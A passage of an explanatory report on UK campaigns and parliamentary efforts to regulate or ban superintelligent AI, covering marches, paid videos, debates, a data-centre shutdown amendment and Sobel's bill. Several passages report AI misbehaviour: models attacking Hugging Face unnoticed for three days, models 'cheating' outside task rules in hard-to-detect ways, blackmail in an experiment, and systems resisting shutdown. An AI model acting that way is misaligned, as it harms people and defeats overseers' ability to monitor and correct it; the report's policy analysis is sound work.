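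PauseAI put the turnout at more than 300, and Pull the Plug, its main partner, estimated 500. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) claimed "thousands", which is hard to believe given the organisers' much lower estimates. Miller calls even the figure of 300 highly uncertain, because nobody could see the whole crowd at once.

Pull the Plug is a newer group that campaigns against the harms AI already causes. Assemble and Mad Youth Organise also joined the march. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that Maxime Fournes, head of PauseAI Global, told the marchers they disagreed about a lot but all wanted to slow down. The alliance may have doubled the turnout, since Miller thinks the two main groups were equally represented. But it made the message less clear, because a politician who saw the march could reasonably have thought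 it was about jobs or art.

The march passed company offices and not Parliament, so most politicians could have learned of it only from the news. *MIT Technology Review*, *The Independent* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered it. The march was tiny compared with pro-Palestinian marches in London, which have drawn more than 300,000 people.

Miller writes that attendance has doubled roughly every seven months, though he warns against taking the exact figure seriously. At that rate, it would take almost seven years to grow from 300 people to the million he imagines marching on Westminster. He expects a serious AI accident to bring people out much sooner. His main argument for building the movement now is that the organisers would need to be ready for that.

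He also imagines 10,000 dedicated volunteers, with 20 in each constituency ready to meet their MP, though covering all 650 constituencies would take 13,000. About 100 people now take part fairly reliably, enough for five constituencies. Attracting politicians to events is difficult too. Miller recalls that two MPs, one peer and four or five staff came when PauseAI UK showed a documentary about Californian AI legislation in Parliament in October 2025.

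### The press and paid videos

The press can get answers that campaigners can't. Google had refused to tell journalists whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but PauseAI UK gave *TIME* its letter before publication, and *TIME*'s article established when AISI had got access. *Fortune* covered the letter the same day in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). Both are American publications, so the coverage may have mattered more to Google than to British voters.

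ControlAI says its work led to 18 media publications between December 2024 and January 2026. Campaigners have little control over how prominently the press runs such stories. Baroness Berger told Ahmed that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, she couldn't believe how far she had to scroll through her news to find the story. If editors gave a real attack so little prominence, they will often give even less to a warning about a future one.

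Campaigns can reach the public without going through editors by paying people who already have an audience. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science series *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. ControlAI hasn't published what it paid. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, planned to spend $100,000 a month on similar work.

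Views are a poor measure of pressure on MPs, because viewers can be anywhere in the world. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the *SciShow* video's 1.8 million views came from different people in Britain. If one in 1,000 of them wrote to an MP, they would send 90 letters, or about one for every seven MPs. The video could still help if it made viewers more receptive to later news, but no published study has tested this.

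Paying for attention also encourages exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the Inquirer that one about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it got 10 million views. The experiment included a detail that supported the new title, but an MP who learned that the original result was about blackmail might trust the next warning less. Sponsored presenters don't always agree with the campaign. Hank Green, who co-created *SciShow*, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

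### Costs, reach and risks

PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. Even if the letter to Google DeepMind had used a whole year's budget, each signature would have cost about £1,600, and the true figure must be much lower. The other costs are harder to separate.

| Route | Main cost | Whom it reaches | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituents' letters | A website, a mailing list and postage | The sender's own MP, usually through staff | Staff treat copies as one item or as spam |
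| Open letter | Under £1,600 per signature | Parliamentarians, the company and the press | People sign a modest request and do nothing more |
| March | Organisers' and volunteers' time | Company staff, passers-by and news readers | A small crowd makes the cause look unpopular |
| Press | Staff time | Politicians and the wider public | Editors ignore the story or change its emphasis |
| Paid video | The creator's fee | Up to 1.8 million views, many of them probably abroad | Exaggeration costs the campaign its credibility |

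The most efficient way to reach a large audience is unlikely to be the most efficient way to influence an MP. Greenpeace's climate campaign before the 2024 election had 2,500 trained volunteers and collected 223,737 pledges from voters, but produced only 10,315 emails to candidates. Campaigns about superintelligence have far fewer volunteers. They might influence MPs more by helping 20 people in one constituency write their own letters and then visit their MP than by persuading another million people to watch a video.

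## Debates, amendments and bills in Parliament

By early December 2026, MPs and peers had questioned ministers about superintelligence, debated it, proposed a power to shut down data centres and introduced a bill to ban it. None of this had changed the law. The government talked about AI very differently by then, though Parliament was probably not the main reason.

### What each procedure can do

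| Procedure | Who can use it | What the government has to do | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | Any backbench MP or peer | Answer, in the Lords normally within ten working days | Puts a position on record |
| Oral question | An MP or peer who gets a slot | Send a minister to answer, including follow-up questions | Tests whether the minister knows more than the prepared answer |
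| Short debate in the Lords | A backbench peer | Reply at the end | Airs a subject, without a vote |
| Westminster Hall debate | A backbench MP | Reply at the end | Airs a subject, without a vote |
| Backbench Business debate | MPs who persuade a committee of backbenchers to give them time | Reply | Can end in a vote, which doesn't bind ministers |
| Amendment | Any MP or peer, while a bill is in their House | Give its view if the House debates the amendment | Changes the law if both Houses agree |
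| Ten Minute Rule bill | A backbench MP | Nothing | A short speech, publicity and a date for a second reading |
| Select committee report | The committee's members | Reply in writing, normally within two months | Recommendations that ministers can reject |
| Letter to the prime minister | Anyone | Nothing | Publicity, and a count of supporters |

Only amendments and bills can change the law, and in the Commons both usually need the government's consent. The other procedures get ministers to respond, but their responses can be uninformative. On 29 October 2025 a peer asked what powers the government was considering over superintelligent AI that threatened national security. Two weeks later Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government whip, answered that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that people must take the possibility seriously, according to Parallel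 Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. She then discussed the rules that already applied to AI. Kanishka Narayan gave MPs almost the same answer in December, so it was probably a standard reply.

### The MI5 warning and the Lords debates of January 2026

In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, warned of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might escape human oversight and control. His warning gave parliamentarians a more respectable way to raise the subject. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted it in a question for short debate and asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

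Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He asked the government to publicly recognise that superintelligence threatened humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He feared there might be only five years left to act. Fairfax went well beyond McCallum's warning, which in the words Fairfax quoted concerned loss of control, not extinction.

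Eleven other peers spoke before the minister, for about three minutes each. Lord Goldsmith wanted to prohibit superintelligence until people knew how to control it. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, agreed with almost everything Fairfax had said but thought five years might be too optimistic. Several speakers used points that ControlAI makes in its briefings. Baroness Foster said that developers grow AI systems rather than build them piece by piece, and Goldsmith quoted Dario Amodei's guess about how little people understand them. Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, said ControlAI's advisers had told her that no technical solution was in sight.

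Other peers had different worries. Baroness Bennett, a Green, was sceptical of the hype about human-level AI and said that a growing number of experts doubted language models could reach that level without at least a physical body. She thought Britain should worry more about depending on systems that stop working in a power cut, and described a blackout in Berlin that had just hit 45,000 households. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, argued that AI would escape control because people had designed systems for which nobody was responsible, not because it suddenly became clever. She also worried about Britain's dependence on American suppliers.

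Baroness Harding, a Conservative, made the most practical suggestion, an inquiry like the one Mary Warnock led into fertility treatment and embryo research from 1982 to 1984. Warnock's inquiry proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos for longer than 14 days. At the time, Harding said, scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days. The limit has lasted 40 years. It is a useful precedent for campaigners because it restricted something not yet possible, and because the inquiry settled public opinion before Parliament passed the law.

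Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that McCallum's warning was about responsibility and not "panic or science fiction scenarios". He said AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and would distribute up to £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI controllable. He added that some experts thought human-level AI could arrive by 2030, and that the government was preparing for the possibility of rapid progress. But he did not mention extinction, and he neither accepted nor rejected a ban.

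Leong said the government wanted to regulate most AI at the point of use, for example when an employer uses it to choose staff. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether this let the developers of general-purpose AI avoid regulation. Leong replied that the government was still working out the right level at which to regulate. Later he said he personally thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in a single AI bill. That is a sensible objection to a comprehensive bill, but Fairfax had asked for a ban on one kind of system.

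Two weeks later, on 22 January, Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town asked an oral question about whether Britain was prepared for both the risks and the opportunities of AI. Because the question covered both, the minister, Leong, could choose which to answer first. He began with the opportunities, listing investment in computing power, start-ups and skills before he mentioned AISI, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

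### The attempts to create a shutdown power

In the January debate, Goldsmith asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. Leong didn't answer him. In March, Alex Sobel proposed an amendment in the Commons to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres in Britain, as a last resort, during an AI emergency. He worked on the amendment with ControlAI. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

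Supporters of an amendment to a government bill don't need to find parliamentary time for it, as they would for a separate bill, because ministers want the main bill to pass. But the amendment has to fit the subject of the main bill. Sobel therefore presented the power as a defence against coordinated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, with an emergency caused by superintelligence as one possible use of it.

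ControlAI also hoped the amendment would put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The definition covered AI that could "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because of the "and", a literal reading would exclude a system that could escape oversight and damage national security without upsetting relations between countries.

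After the March amendment, the issue came up again in September, when Lord Clement-Jones proposed an emergency shutdown power in the Lords. No party has a majority there, so the Lords can pass an amendment that ministers oppose, although the Commons can remove it. The government rejected the proposal, arguing that a shutdown in Britain would not stop AI systems elsewhere.

This is a good argument against the idea that a British switch would stop an attack by an AI system running in another country, but a weaker one against the narrower proposal, which concerned data centres in Britain. Switching off a British data centre would help if a dangerous system were running there and had not already copied itself elsewhere. The government also wants far more data centres, so a shutdown power would have more to cover each year. Leong told peers in January that new AI growth zones would make gigawatts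 of capacity available by 2030.

A more serious difficulty is knowing when to use it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for three days in July before OpenAI worked out that they were responsible. Unless somebody monitored the systems and companies had a duty to report incidents, ministers would give the order too late. Ministers would also have to decide which hospitals, banks and public services could lose their computers as a result.

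### Questions that got other answers

Ministers continued to answer questions about extreme risks by describing what they were doing about more immediate ones. In May 2026 an MP mentioned warnings that AI could pose existential risks on a par with nuclear weapons, and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The minister cited existing rules on how people use AI and new powers over unregulated chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act, according to Westminster Brief, which reproduces parliamentary exchanges. A law on chatbots can protect their users, but it does little about the risk that a company loses control of a model it is still testing.

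On 4 June Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, led a short debate in the Lords on the case for a cross-sector AI bill. His earlier private member's bill had its first reading, a formality without debate, on 4 March 2025, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no later stage. Private members' bills lapse at the end of a session, so this one ended in the spring of 2026. The debate was less ambitious than a bill, but a minister had to reply to it.

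A peer tried again in July, asking whether Britain would follow Australia in adopting mandatory AI standards. He said nine in ten of the British public clearly wanted them. Westminster Brief records that the minister, who had just said the government would "legislate where we need to", one sector at a time, replied by talking about investment in infrastructure and growth zones. Polling supported the peer, but the public gave the issue low priority, so the minister could ignore the polling with little political risk.

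### The "recognition" of July 2026

At the end of July, *Fortune* published an article by Ahmed with a headline saying that politicians in London increasingly thought AI should be "formally recognized" as a threat to national and global security. The article describes a campaign for the government to do so, supported by more than 125 lawmakers. These are the supporters of ControlAI's statement, who signed as individuals and include members of the devolved legislatures. Neither House of Parliament voted on the statement, and no official body had formally recognised AI as such a threat.

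The government has not formally recognised superintelligence as a security threat, though the campaign's wording can suggest otherwise. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel described himself and the other supporters as "recognising" that superintelligence threatens security in Britain and abroad, but Baroness Berger told Ahmed that she still hoped for formal recognition. The government came fairly close in January, when Leong said that advanced AI had become relevant to national security. But he was talking about advanced AI in general, and his statement created no new duties or powers.

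Formally recognising superintelligence as a security threat would help campaigners in the next debate but wouldn't oblige anyone to act. The government would also need to take practical steps, such as adding superintelligence to its register of national risks, making a minister responsible for it and planning for it as it does for a pandemic.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 7 September 2026, the day before Sobel introduced his bill, Narayan (2026) published *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement on the summer's AI incidents. He said that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. If he was right, the incidents were a reason to enforce good practice rather than to ban anything. But he also wrote that public safety and national security could be at significant risk if AI capabilities advanced faster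 than the methods for controlling them. He promised money for dealing with incidents and said the government would consider clearer cyber security guidance for autonomous AI, but he did not announce a bill on frontier AI.

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher speak for ten minutes in favour of a new law. One opponent may then speak for the same length of time, and the House decides whether to let the MP introduce the bill. The Commons gave Sobel permission on 8 September, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)*. The House often lets MPs introduce such bills without a vote, so permission is weak evidence of how many MPs support a bill.

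The bill has four main parts:

- **The definition.** A system counts as superintelligence if it could seriously damage British security because it can overcome or bypass the relevant human authorities.
- **The prohibition.** Nobody may develop, deploy or operate such a system.
- **The precursors.** The government would monitor and restrict resources and inputs that could materially contribute to developing one.
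- **The international aim.** The government would work towards agreement among countries to prohibit the most powerful systems.

Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes superintelligence by its effects, which avoids the problem of measuring intelligence.

The disadvantage is that somebody has to judge what a system could do before it does it. A developer might not know it had built a banned system until it tested the finished model. People could also disagree about whether existing models would be banned. AI tools appear to have helped with the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November, which led the department to take services offline. A lawyer could argue that a model able to do this to several departments at once already makes human authorities ineffective. Another could reply that the criminals using it did the damage. Parliament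 would need to decide which of them was right, because the first lawyer's interpretation could ban existing models capable of hacking.

Since superintelligence doesn't exist yet, controls on its precursors would probably have the most practical effect. The stated purposes of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a version published before Sobel introduced his, are to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to monitor, restrict and in some cases prohibit what could lead to it. The obvious precursors to control are advanced chips, large data centres and very large training runs. Goldsmith had told peers in January that advanced chips depend on a small supply of specialised machines, which makes the chips easier to track than software.

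A data centre that could help develop superintelligence can also store hospital records or run a weather model. The bill's effect therefore depends largely on how much an input has to contribute before the restrictions apply. A low threshold would make the bill a licensing law for much of the AI industry, while with a high one the restrictions might not apply to anything until it was too late.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) presents Sobel's bill together with a similar one proposed in the United States by Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar. The American bill would halt AI development more generally until the country had safety regulations, according to Mondaq, whereas Sobel's would let companies continue with less powerful systems.

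### The letter to Burnham and the government's reply

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, the government said it would not support a ban but was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to change his mind.

They also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement, starting with "a coalition of the willing". According to Stan, the signatories included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service. Labour's John McDonnell signed, as did Goldsmith, Foster and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin. Such a list makes the cause harder to dismiss as eccentric. It also shows that support is weakest among serving ministers, who run departments and have posts to lose.

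The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It did not have to offer an alternative, and in October it still had not agreed on one. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

### A different case for an AI bill

On 14 September, while the letter was still in the news, the Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for an AI bill. Sobel chairs the committee, but its reasons differed from those behind his own bill and did not depend on a belief in superintelligence. The committee was concerned with AI's effects on people's rights, including privacy and protection from discrimination, which are at stake even when a public body or an employer uses ordinary software.

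The two proposals would also regulate different things. Sobel's bill would not help a woman whose benefit claim was rejected by a biased program. A human rights bill might give her a remedy but leave a company free to build a system that nobody could control. The proposals overlap mainly on supervision, because the committee criticised the lack of legal powers to test models, and any ban would need inspectors with those powers.

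A committee's report usually carries more weight than a letter because members of several parties have heard evidence and agreed on the text, and the government is expected to respond. The broader bill could attract support from far more MPs than a ban on superintelligence would. The risk for campaigners is that ministers could then pass a law on biased decisions and say that they had dealt with AI.

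### What happened on 13 November

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principles, on Friday 13 November. There seems to be no published report of a debate or vote on it that day, and it very probably never came up.

The Commons considers private members' bills on some Fridays, from 9.30 am to 2.30 pm. The first bill listed that day was on housing and second homes, from the Liberal Democrat Andrew George, followed by bills on cancer, coastal health and gambling, according to UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026). Even George's bill failed to get through. ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026) reported him saying that ministers had blocked it and called his proposals unworkable. The Welsh government already had a similar policy, so his proposal was much more familiar than a ban on superintelligence.

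When time runs out, a clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and a single shout of "Object" stops a bill. In the record for 4 July 2025 in Parallel Parliament (2025), MPs objected to bills on abusive lawsuits, ticket sales and garden peat within a few lines of each other, without giving their names or any reasons. Each sponsor then picked another Friday. This can happen repeatedly until the session ends and the bill lapses.

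Getting to the top of the list wouldn't have been enough either. Opponents can keep talking until 2.30, and ending the debate sooner requires at least 100 MPs to vote for it. In May 2026, ControlAI listed 44 MPs as supporters. All of them would have had to stay in London on a Friday, when many MPs work in their constituencies, and bring 56 colleagues with them.

Sobel must have known that his bill was unlikely to pass. Private members' bills very rarely become law because parliamentary time is so short, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. He wrote that his proposal would compel the government to reckon with the threat. The bill succeeded in getting publicity and an official reply, and it gave later MPs a text they could improve or attach to another bill.

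### The first debate in the Commons chamber

On 19 November Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led a debate that he called the first in the main Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. According to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026), he wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems, restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence" and British leadership through the G20. The Backbench Business Committee gave Lake the time for the debate, so he didn't need the government's agreement.

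Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* confirms that the November debate took place, but it is unclear how that debate relates to one announced for the evening of 26 October in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026). The October debate may have been postponed or held outside the main chamber, or Lake may have been wrong to call the November debate the first. MPs had already discussed AI safety in Westminster Hall in December 2025.

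Even if Lake's claim is right, the milestone is modest. MPs spent far more time on the subject in 2026 than in earlier years, but the main chamber did not debate it until three years after the Bletchley Park summit, when a member of a party with four MPs requested the debate.

### Whether Parliament changed policy

Fairfax's requests from January are a convenient way to measure how far the government had moved by the end of the year.

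| What Fairfax asked for | The position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public recognition of the extinction threat | A minister said he was worried, but the government had not adopted this as its position |
| No development of superintelligence in Britain | Refused |
| An international agreement to prohibit it | Burnham wanted a G20 agreement on keeping AI under human control, without a ban |

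In early December, Times Radio asked the AI minister, Narayan, whether he agreed with an expert who said the possibility of human extinction kept her up at night. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied, according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. He then moved on to Britain's dependence on foreign technology companies, so it is unclear how much weight he meant to give extinction. His answer was still very different from Leong's speech eleven months earlier.

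Burnham's policy had also moved towards what the campaigners wanted. He took up the G20, as the MPs and peers who wrote to him had asked, but he might have done so anyway, since a host country has to choose themes for its summit and AI was an obvious one after that summer. The agreement he described would not prohibit anything.

The people who followed Burnham's change of mind most closely gave other explanations. Tom Ough, writing on UnHerd, thought it had taken the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the letter from AISI to get him "truly exercised" about AI, according to The Week. Burnham relied on AISI's letter and praised Narayan. He had also spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before he gave evidence to MPs. Downing Street's account of that evidence mentions neither Sobel's bill nor the letter from MPs and peers. This doesn't rule out that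 they had some influence, since a prime minister would rather credit his own officials than his critics.

Campaigners had asked since March for a shutdown power in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the government turned it down. Within days of the attack on the department, Downing Street promised its own amendment, which would commit ministers to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. The review was a small concession, but it came faster than anything the campaigners had obtained. Ministers were responding to visible damage and to a problem that more cyber security could plausibly fix.

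Parliament influenced when and how the government explained its policy. Burnham set out his policy because the Liaison Committee had called him to answer questions, and without Sobel's bill the government might never have had to say whether it supported a ban. Debates like Fairfax's also leave a record that makes it embarrassing for ministers to claim later that nobody warned them. However, the law on developing frontier AI has not changed since Fairfax spoke.

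The government's next reply, due by convention in January 2027, is to the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which called in November for an AI Safety and Security Bill. The committee did not ask for a ban on superintelligence, so ministers cannot dismiss its proposal with the answer they gave Sobel.

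## Disputes over what to say and what to ask for

Campaigners who believe superintelligence could end humanity disagree about whether to tell MPs this, which law to ask for, and whether to work in public. Some critics think campaigners should stop raising awareness of the risk.

### Whether to talk about extinction

ControlAI explicitly names extinction as a risk. García Martínez argues that campaigners who believe AI could wipe out humanity do not help lawmakers by hiding that belief. Being explicit also has a practical purpose, because a minister who hears only about cyberattacks will look for protection against cyberattacks, and could provide it without making it any harder to build a system that nobody can control.

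Lord Browne, the former defence secretary, also talks about extinction but relies more on national security. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI in 2026, he compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. He expects a superintelligent system to be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, none of which a nuclear weapon can do. He argues that anyone who built such a system would be giving the most powerful weapon ever made control over itself.

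Browne also recalls that some scientists feared the first atomic test in 1945 might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. He writes that AI scientists have offered no such reassurance. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that the danger is large. The physicists understood the reaction well enough to calculate the risk, but nobody understands AI well enough to calculate whether its risk is high or negligible.

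Security is a familiar subject for ministers, who already have officials, budgets and laws for it. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, wrote an open letter to Andy Burnham and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, urging the United Nations to intervene in "the unsafe development of super intelligence", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Jones argued that governments must step in whether or not the warnings were genuine, which requires ministers to accept even less than the security argument does. An MP can agree with him without having a view on extinction, but may then see no reason to support something as drastic as a ban.

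Other campaigners start with the economy. The LabourList article tells Labour readers that Britain deserves "the right kind of growth", and that a law against superintelligence would redirect companies towards useful tools. Message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues support starting with jobs, but the remedies for job losses, such as retraining and higher benefits, do nothing to prevent superintelligence.

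No published experiment has compared these openings on MPs or peers. Hoes and Gilardi showed that headlines about catastrophe make the public more concerned about it, but lawmakers may react differently. ControlAI's list of supporters doesn't show which opening works better, because the statement they support mentions extinction but its central claim is about security. One reader commented on García Martínez's post that AI's critics sounded too technical and too apocalyptic in the media for ordinary people to follow.

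ControlAI uses both messages. Its staff discuss extinction in meetings, while its bill defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to national security. This is probably sensible, because a court could more easily decide whether a system can disable public authorities than whether it can kill everyone.

### Bans, licences, shutdown powers and tests

In 2025 ControlAI was asking for a licensing system under an independent regulator. In a comment below her post, García Martínez listed three licences:

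- **Training:** developers would need one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.
- **Computing:** cloud companies would need one if their machines could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would also have to track their hardware and check who their customers were.
- **Applications:** developers would need one to build products that made a licensed model more capable.

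A cloud company at the second threshold would need 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to reach the first (10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷). The computing licence would therefore cover many companies too small to train the largest models quickly. That would make it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by splitting its work between suppliers, but it would also burden companies with no such customers.

The regulator could also ban particular dangers, including superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and AI that accesses outside systems or networks. Many chatbots already search the web, so a strict ban on outside access would take popular products off the market. The regulator would have to decide which kinds of access were dangerous.

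Another weakness of limits on computing is that developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit would gradually miss more dangerous models. Yassamin Ansari and Greg Casar's bill in the US House of Representatives also uses 10²⁵ operations to define advanced AI, but it would have a new AI department adjust the figure every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

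Alex Sobel's bill of September 2026 goes further than licensing and would prohibit superintelligence. On its own, such a law would have little effect on most of the companies trying to build it. It would bind Google DeepMind's researchers in London, but Google could move their work to California. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developers could continue in their home countries. Britain could ban the sale or use of a superintelligent system on its territory, but this would be poor protection against a system that had escaped control elsewhere.

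Browne accepts that Britain cannot solve the problem alone. He wants the country to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. He reasons that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree. But a government may believe it could control its own system. Some company heads already think this way, according to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*. Elon Musk, for example, warned in 2016 that Google DeepMind might create an AI dictatorship, but now maintains that people can trust his own company to develop superintelligence.

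Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, calls the solutions that he and others propose "unrealistic and ineffectual". For now, American politics supports the claim that they are unrealistic. The Standard reported that Ansari and Casar's bill and a matching one from Senator Bernie Sanders had gone no further than committees. An executive order from President Trump also rules out requiring companies to get a licence before they release new models.

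Still, a British ban could be useful later if American politics changed, because other countries could copy a law that had already worked. The ban would cost Britain little if it applied only to superintelligence, which nobody can yet sell. Controls on chips, data centres and research would cost more, as would companies moving abroad to avoid them.

Martha Dacombe thinks campaigners are directing their concern at the wrong target, in ways likely to make Britain more vulnerable. In *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026), she points out that AISI has had early access to models only through the goodwill of American companies and now, officials suspect, of the American government. She wants Britain to make more use of its soft power, its ability to attract and persuade. But Anthropic had just withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and this failure of goodwill also supports the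 case for a legal right to examine models. A company could respond to such a right by not selling the model in Britain, which would hurt British users but might also lose the company a valuable market.

A related disagreement is over who should enforce the rules. The LabourList article proposes making AISI the regulator because it has the expertise, while the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a separate body. Developers may tell AISI less if it can also punish them, though this matters less if they stop showing it their newest models anyway.

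Testing has limits even when companies cooperate. AISI has studied how models "cheat" by doing things outside their task or against its rules. Its findings suggest that more capable models may cheat in more damaging ways that are harder to detect, according to Mondaq. Browne objects that AISI can examine a dangerous system but has no power to stop anyone from building it. Both a licensing system and a ban would need good tests, so better testing is useful whichever Parliament chooses.

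The emergency shutdown power that Lord Clement-Jones proposed would at least let ministers act, but Mondaq's briefing argues that it could work only with international agreement on when and how to use it. The New Humanist article warns that frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers, suspend freedoms and regret it once the fear has passed. Parliament could reduce this danger by making any shutdown order expire after a few days unless MPs renewed it.

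A law that copied rules from elsewhere might be the easiest to pass. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on extreme dangers from the most capable models. All three require developers to report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A British version would not prevent superintelligence, but ministers would struggle to argue that it would drive companies away, because most of the leading ones will have to follow similar rules anyway.

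### Whether to campaign in public

Research institutes generally advise officials quietly. This lets officials ask basic questions without committing themselves, and lets advisers admit doubts that a campaigner might leave out. It also gives political parties nothing to oppose. The best British evidence for this approach is the letter from AISI's directors, which Burnham read from when he set out his policy in November 2026.

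However, AISI is part of the government, so an outside institute can't expect the same attention. Also, three years after AISI was founded, the UK still had no law on frontier AI. AISI's staff can hardly criticise ministers in public for ignoring their advice, so voters may never learn what they advised.

David Krueger, an AI safety expert, has tried both routes. He helped set up the British institute, but has since called many of the methods "silly" and "BS", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* He now runs Evitable, which campaigns to end the race to build superintelligence through limits enforced by governments. One person's change of approach is weak evidence about which route works better, but it shows that not all campaigners misunderstand how officials work.

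Public campaigns risk making the subject partisan. In the United States, a ban on superintelligence already looks like a cause of the left. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as a sign of how progressive Democrats were approaching AI before the November elections, and gave it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Ansari later wanted a ban at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". Trump called the extinction risk a "hoax" on 14 September, according to Clubic. By then, people who appeared to be on the right were spreading lies about Jacob Coxon, as Marcus wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026).

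American voters seem less divided than their politicians. Clubic reports that 44% of 2024 Trump voters wanted a pause in AI development and 40% wanted it to continue. In France, 56% of voters for the left-wing alliance supported a pause, as did 51% of supporters of Emmanuel Macron's centrist alliance and 48% of voters for the far-right National Rally. Voters in both countries had already heard many warnings, so public campaigning does not inevitably split them along party lines.

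British parties have been unusually cooperative so far. García Martínez was surprised to find no backlash against Rishi Sunak's focus on extreme risks. Labour kept the institute that the Conservatives had founded, and promised to strengthen it. Sobel belongs to the governing party, so the main dispute over his bill is between ministers and backbenchers. But the Greens and Plaid Cymru are far more enthusiastic about ControlAI's campaign than the Conservatives are. If that gap persists, Conservative voters could come to see the campaign as a left-wing cause, even though ControlAI gives every party the same message.

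Warnings may also lose credibility if no disaster follows. Coxon said people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Lord Fairfax told peers in January 2026 that there might be only five years left to act. If humanity is alive and well in 2031, many people will remember these as false alarms, although neither man said disaster was certain. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* compares such claims with the apocalyptic predictions of some environmentalists. It argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit and require less sweeping measures.

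A few years without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the warnings were wrong. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the chance of extinction within ten years is 10% or that it is practically zero. If the 10% is spread evenly over the decade, humanity has about a 95% chance of surviving the first five years even if the higher estimate is right. After five years without a disaster, that person should lower their confidence in the higher estimate only from 50% to about 49% (0.95 ÷ 1.95). Voters and MPs are unlikely to reason this way, so campaigners would be wise to avoid predicting dates. They could instead warn of things people can check sooner, such as AI models becoming harder for testers to examine each year.

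Sceptics can lose credibility in the same way. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* noted some evidence that AI's improvement had recently slowed. A year later, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company. The public has not yet stopped listening to repeated warnings. Coxon's posts had an enormous effect even though, as Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out, people had been making similar claims for years. The attacks that summer probably made the old warning more believable.

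### Whether to raise awareness at all

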